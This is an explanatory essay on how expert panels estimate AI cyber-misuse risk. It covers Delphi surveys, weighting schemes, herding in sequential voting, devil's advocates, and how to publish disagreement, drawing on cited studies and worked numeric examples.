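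The experts worked in two separate groups because Murray and colleagues wanted no more than about five people in each discussion. Both groups had the same data. Their average estimates were about one percentage point apart after the first exercise, but 42% and 28% after the second. One group thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that such exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks.

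Anyone who had seen only one of the groups would have thought the experts largely agreed. Three members of the more worried group, for example, began the fourth exercise at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended it at 55%, 60% and 60%. With so few people, the groups could have differed because of who happened to be in each, but the researchers would have had a harder time finding the disagreement with a single group.

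A larger project by some of the same researchers, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. They made estimates before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters. For one type of ransomware attack alone, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, giving a best guess, an uncertainty range and reasons for each. The process can take weeks or months, so a panel could use it for a few important questions but not for every sentence of a report.

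Delphi can include far more people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw how their colleagues had answered and read their anonymous reasons. On average, they gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, and 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable ones. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or, at a much lower threshold, a financial loss of $100 billion.

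The experts remained most divided over how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. Later rounds showed the experts their previous answers already filled in, which saved them time but may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

None of these projects could show that its estimates were accurate, since the disasters haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments, such as studies that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. The cyberattack panel could ask its members to predict the results of day-long tests, have the developer run the tests, and find out within weeks whose predictions were accurate.

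Some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. The December 2025 project gave one model five invented professional backgrounds and compared its answers with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play both the experts and the mediator who summarises their arguments. Using models makes it easy to run a procedure many times, but five characters played by one model will probably share many of its mistakes.

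### Combining the estimates

The simplest way to combine estimates is to give each member equal weight. An extreme estimate affects the mean more than the median, which is harmful if the member who gave it misread the question but helpful if she is the only one who understood it. A panel should therefore ask members with extreme estimates for their reasons before it chooses a statistic that gives those estimates little influence.

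Another option is to give confident members more weight. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, explain the best way to do this for a yes-or-no question. If a member has a probability *c* of being right, her vote should have the weight

log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Suppose two members of the cyberattack panel are each 55% sure that the model is harmless, while the head of IT is 80% sure that it is dangerous. In an ordinary vote, "harmless" wins two to one. In a weighted vote, her odds of 4 to 1 are divided by their combined odds of about 1.5 to 1, so the odds that the model is dangerous are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

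Meyen and colleagues found that people do something similar to confidence-weighted voting when they talk. They had 21 students in groups of three judge whether a series of red and blue discs came from a fair coin or a biased one. Each student saw a different series and reported their confidence before the discussion. The groups' decisions were as accurate as a confidence-weighted vote and more accurate than a simple majority, although the groups weighted their members somewhat more equally than the confidence-weighted vote would.

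The formula works only if members' evidence is independent and their stated confidence is accurate. If the head of IT is right only 60% of the time when she says 80%, the evidence in the example is almost balanced. The experts in the December 2025 project also differed widely in how they used uncertainty ranges. Some gave much wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, while others hardly did so (correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8). A panel that gave more weight to narrow ranges could therefore give overconfident members more influence.

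A panel can instead weight its members by how well they answer test questions with known answers. Roger Cooke's well-known method gives more weight to experts whose uncertainty ranges are accurate and narrow. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on questions they had not used to set the weights. It beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a combined measure of statistical accuracy and informativeness. But the advantage came from informativeness, since equal weights were more statistically accurate.

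Weighting members by their accuracy on test questions is difficult for AI risk because suitable questions are hard to find. Predicting next month's benchmark scores takes a different skill from judging whether a model could shut down a hospital. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to how much danger they expected in the long run. These weights seem most useful for technical questions that resemble the test questions.

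Suppose the panel in the five-member example weights its members by their performance on test questions, giving the superforecaster 40%, the evaluation specialist 30% and the others 10% each. The combined estimate is then 18.8%. If the head of IT instead gets 40% because she is the most confident, and the others get 15% each, it is 26.8%. Both figures are above the 10% threshold, as are the mean and the median, so the choice of method would not change the recommendation, although hearing one another's facts did change it. With a 20% threshold, however, the recommendation would depend on the method, so a panel should choose one before it sees the estimates.

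### Voting in turn or at once

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees used to vote in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In the late 2000s the agency switched to simultaneous voting, in which members learn their colleagues' votes only after casting their own. In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied the committees' votes and found evidence that some members followed earlier voters instead of their own judgment under the old procedure.

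Herding can harm a panel's judgment even when each member acts reasonably. Suppose members each read the evidence correctly 70% of the time and vote in turn without discussing it. If the first two vote "harmless", the third has good reason to agree even if her own reading is "dangerous", because two readings outweigh one. Every later member can reason the same way, so the remaining votes add no information.

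| Members | Right when voting in turn | Right when voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84% | 90% |
| 61 | 84% | more than 99.9% |

In this example, voting in turn removes the entire benefit of having 61 members. Real panels discuss the evidence before they vote, so the loss should be smaller. But discussion also lets members follow whoever speaks first, and a simultaneous vote at the end comes too late to prevent that. Asking members for private estimates before the meeting would do more to keep their judgments independent.

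It is harder to say whether the FDA's decisions improved. The agency tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at around the same time, so comparing votes before and after the switch would mix the effects of the two changes. Less agreement after the switch would make a unanimous vote more informative, but it wouldn't show that the votes had become more accurate.

### Devil's advocates, specialists, chairs and staff

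A devil's advocate is a member whose job is to argue against the group's favourite option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. It also notes that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the right answer is harder to find. The conflict matters more on a panel whose members work together for two or three years than in a laboratory group that never meets again.

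People also know that the advocate is acting. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone played the part. Assigned dissenters also had mixed effects on the language models in the HiddenBench tests. A panel that already has a real dissenter should probably let her speak and not appoint an advocate. If it has none, it could give somebody a narrower task, such as listing ways a dangerous model could have failed all ten test runs.

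It seems more promising to tell the whole group what each member specialises in. *Expert roles and information exchange during discussion* (Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum, 1995) tested this with a murder mystery. Groups discussed more of the clues that only one member had when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. Telling only the specialists about their own role didn't help. An AI panel could circulate a list of what each member has seen first-hand, as well as their job titles.

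A neutral chair is a sensible precaution, but little direct evidence supports it. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, a sixth person recorded each group's answer and took no part in the discussion. Superforecasters led the workshop for the December 2025 project. Neither study included groups whose leader had a stake in the answer, so they can't show how much neutrality helped.

Shared staff analysis gives every member the same question and the same facts, but it can also give them all the same mistake. For the malware study, the researchers drafted summaries of the exercises with the help of a language model, and one of the exercises' creators checked them. If he had missed an important error, it would have misled both groups. Members may also overlook information in a shared file. In the December 2025 project, one expert estimated that a quantity would be three times lower with AI than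 the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Staff could reduce these problems by asking members for their own facts first and marking in the file which claims come only from the developer.

Coffeng and colleagues tried discussion aids on Dutch board members, who found them useful but showed no detectable improvement. That members like a procedure is therefore not enough reason for a panel to keep it. Most tests of such tools also use short, artificial tasks. After reviewing three decades of hidden-profile research, Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) recommend studying settings closer to the way real teams work.

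### Publishing the disagreement

Even good estimates are of little use to a government if the panel reduces them to a sentence that everyone can sign. The five members in the example could publish "the model may pose cybersecurity risks", or they could publish that their median estimate is 20% and that none of them put the chance below 12%.

A vote count is the easiest of these to understand. The Commission would learn a lot from knowing whether an alert from the EU's Scientific Panel got 31 votes or 58. But a count doesn't show why members hold their views or how strongly they hold them.

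Estimates show more, but a range from lowest to highest makes large panels look more divided than small ones. If members' estimates fall randomly and evenly within a band, the gap between the lowest and highest of *n* estimates averages (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the band's width. That is 67% for five members and 95% for 40, even though the larger panel disagrees no more. The range of the middle half of the estimates depends much less on panel size, so it suits large panels better. The US Federal Reserve avoids the problem by publishing every policymaker's interest-rate projection as an unnamed dot on a chart.

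A minority report lets dissenters explain themselves without weakening the main text. Its main drawback is that readers can pick the view they like. A developer could accurately quote the member who said 12%, and a campaign group could just as accurately quote the one who said 40%.

Publishing the vote count next to the minority's argument doesn't fully solve this. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers, and they were less able to tell issues with a strong consensus from those without one.

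This is a reason to keep minority reports short and specific, but not to suppress them. If a report says "Two members consider the model safe", the developer can quote it but nobody can check it. It is more useful to write "Two members doubt that a model can stay undetected for a whole day, and would support a delay if it did so in a realistic test", because the developer then knows which test to run next.
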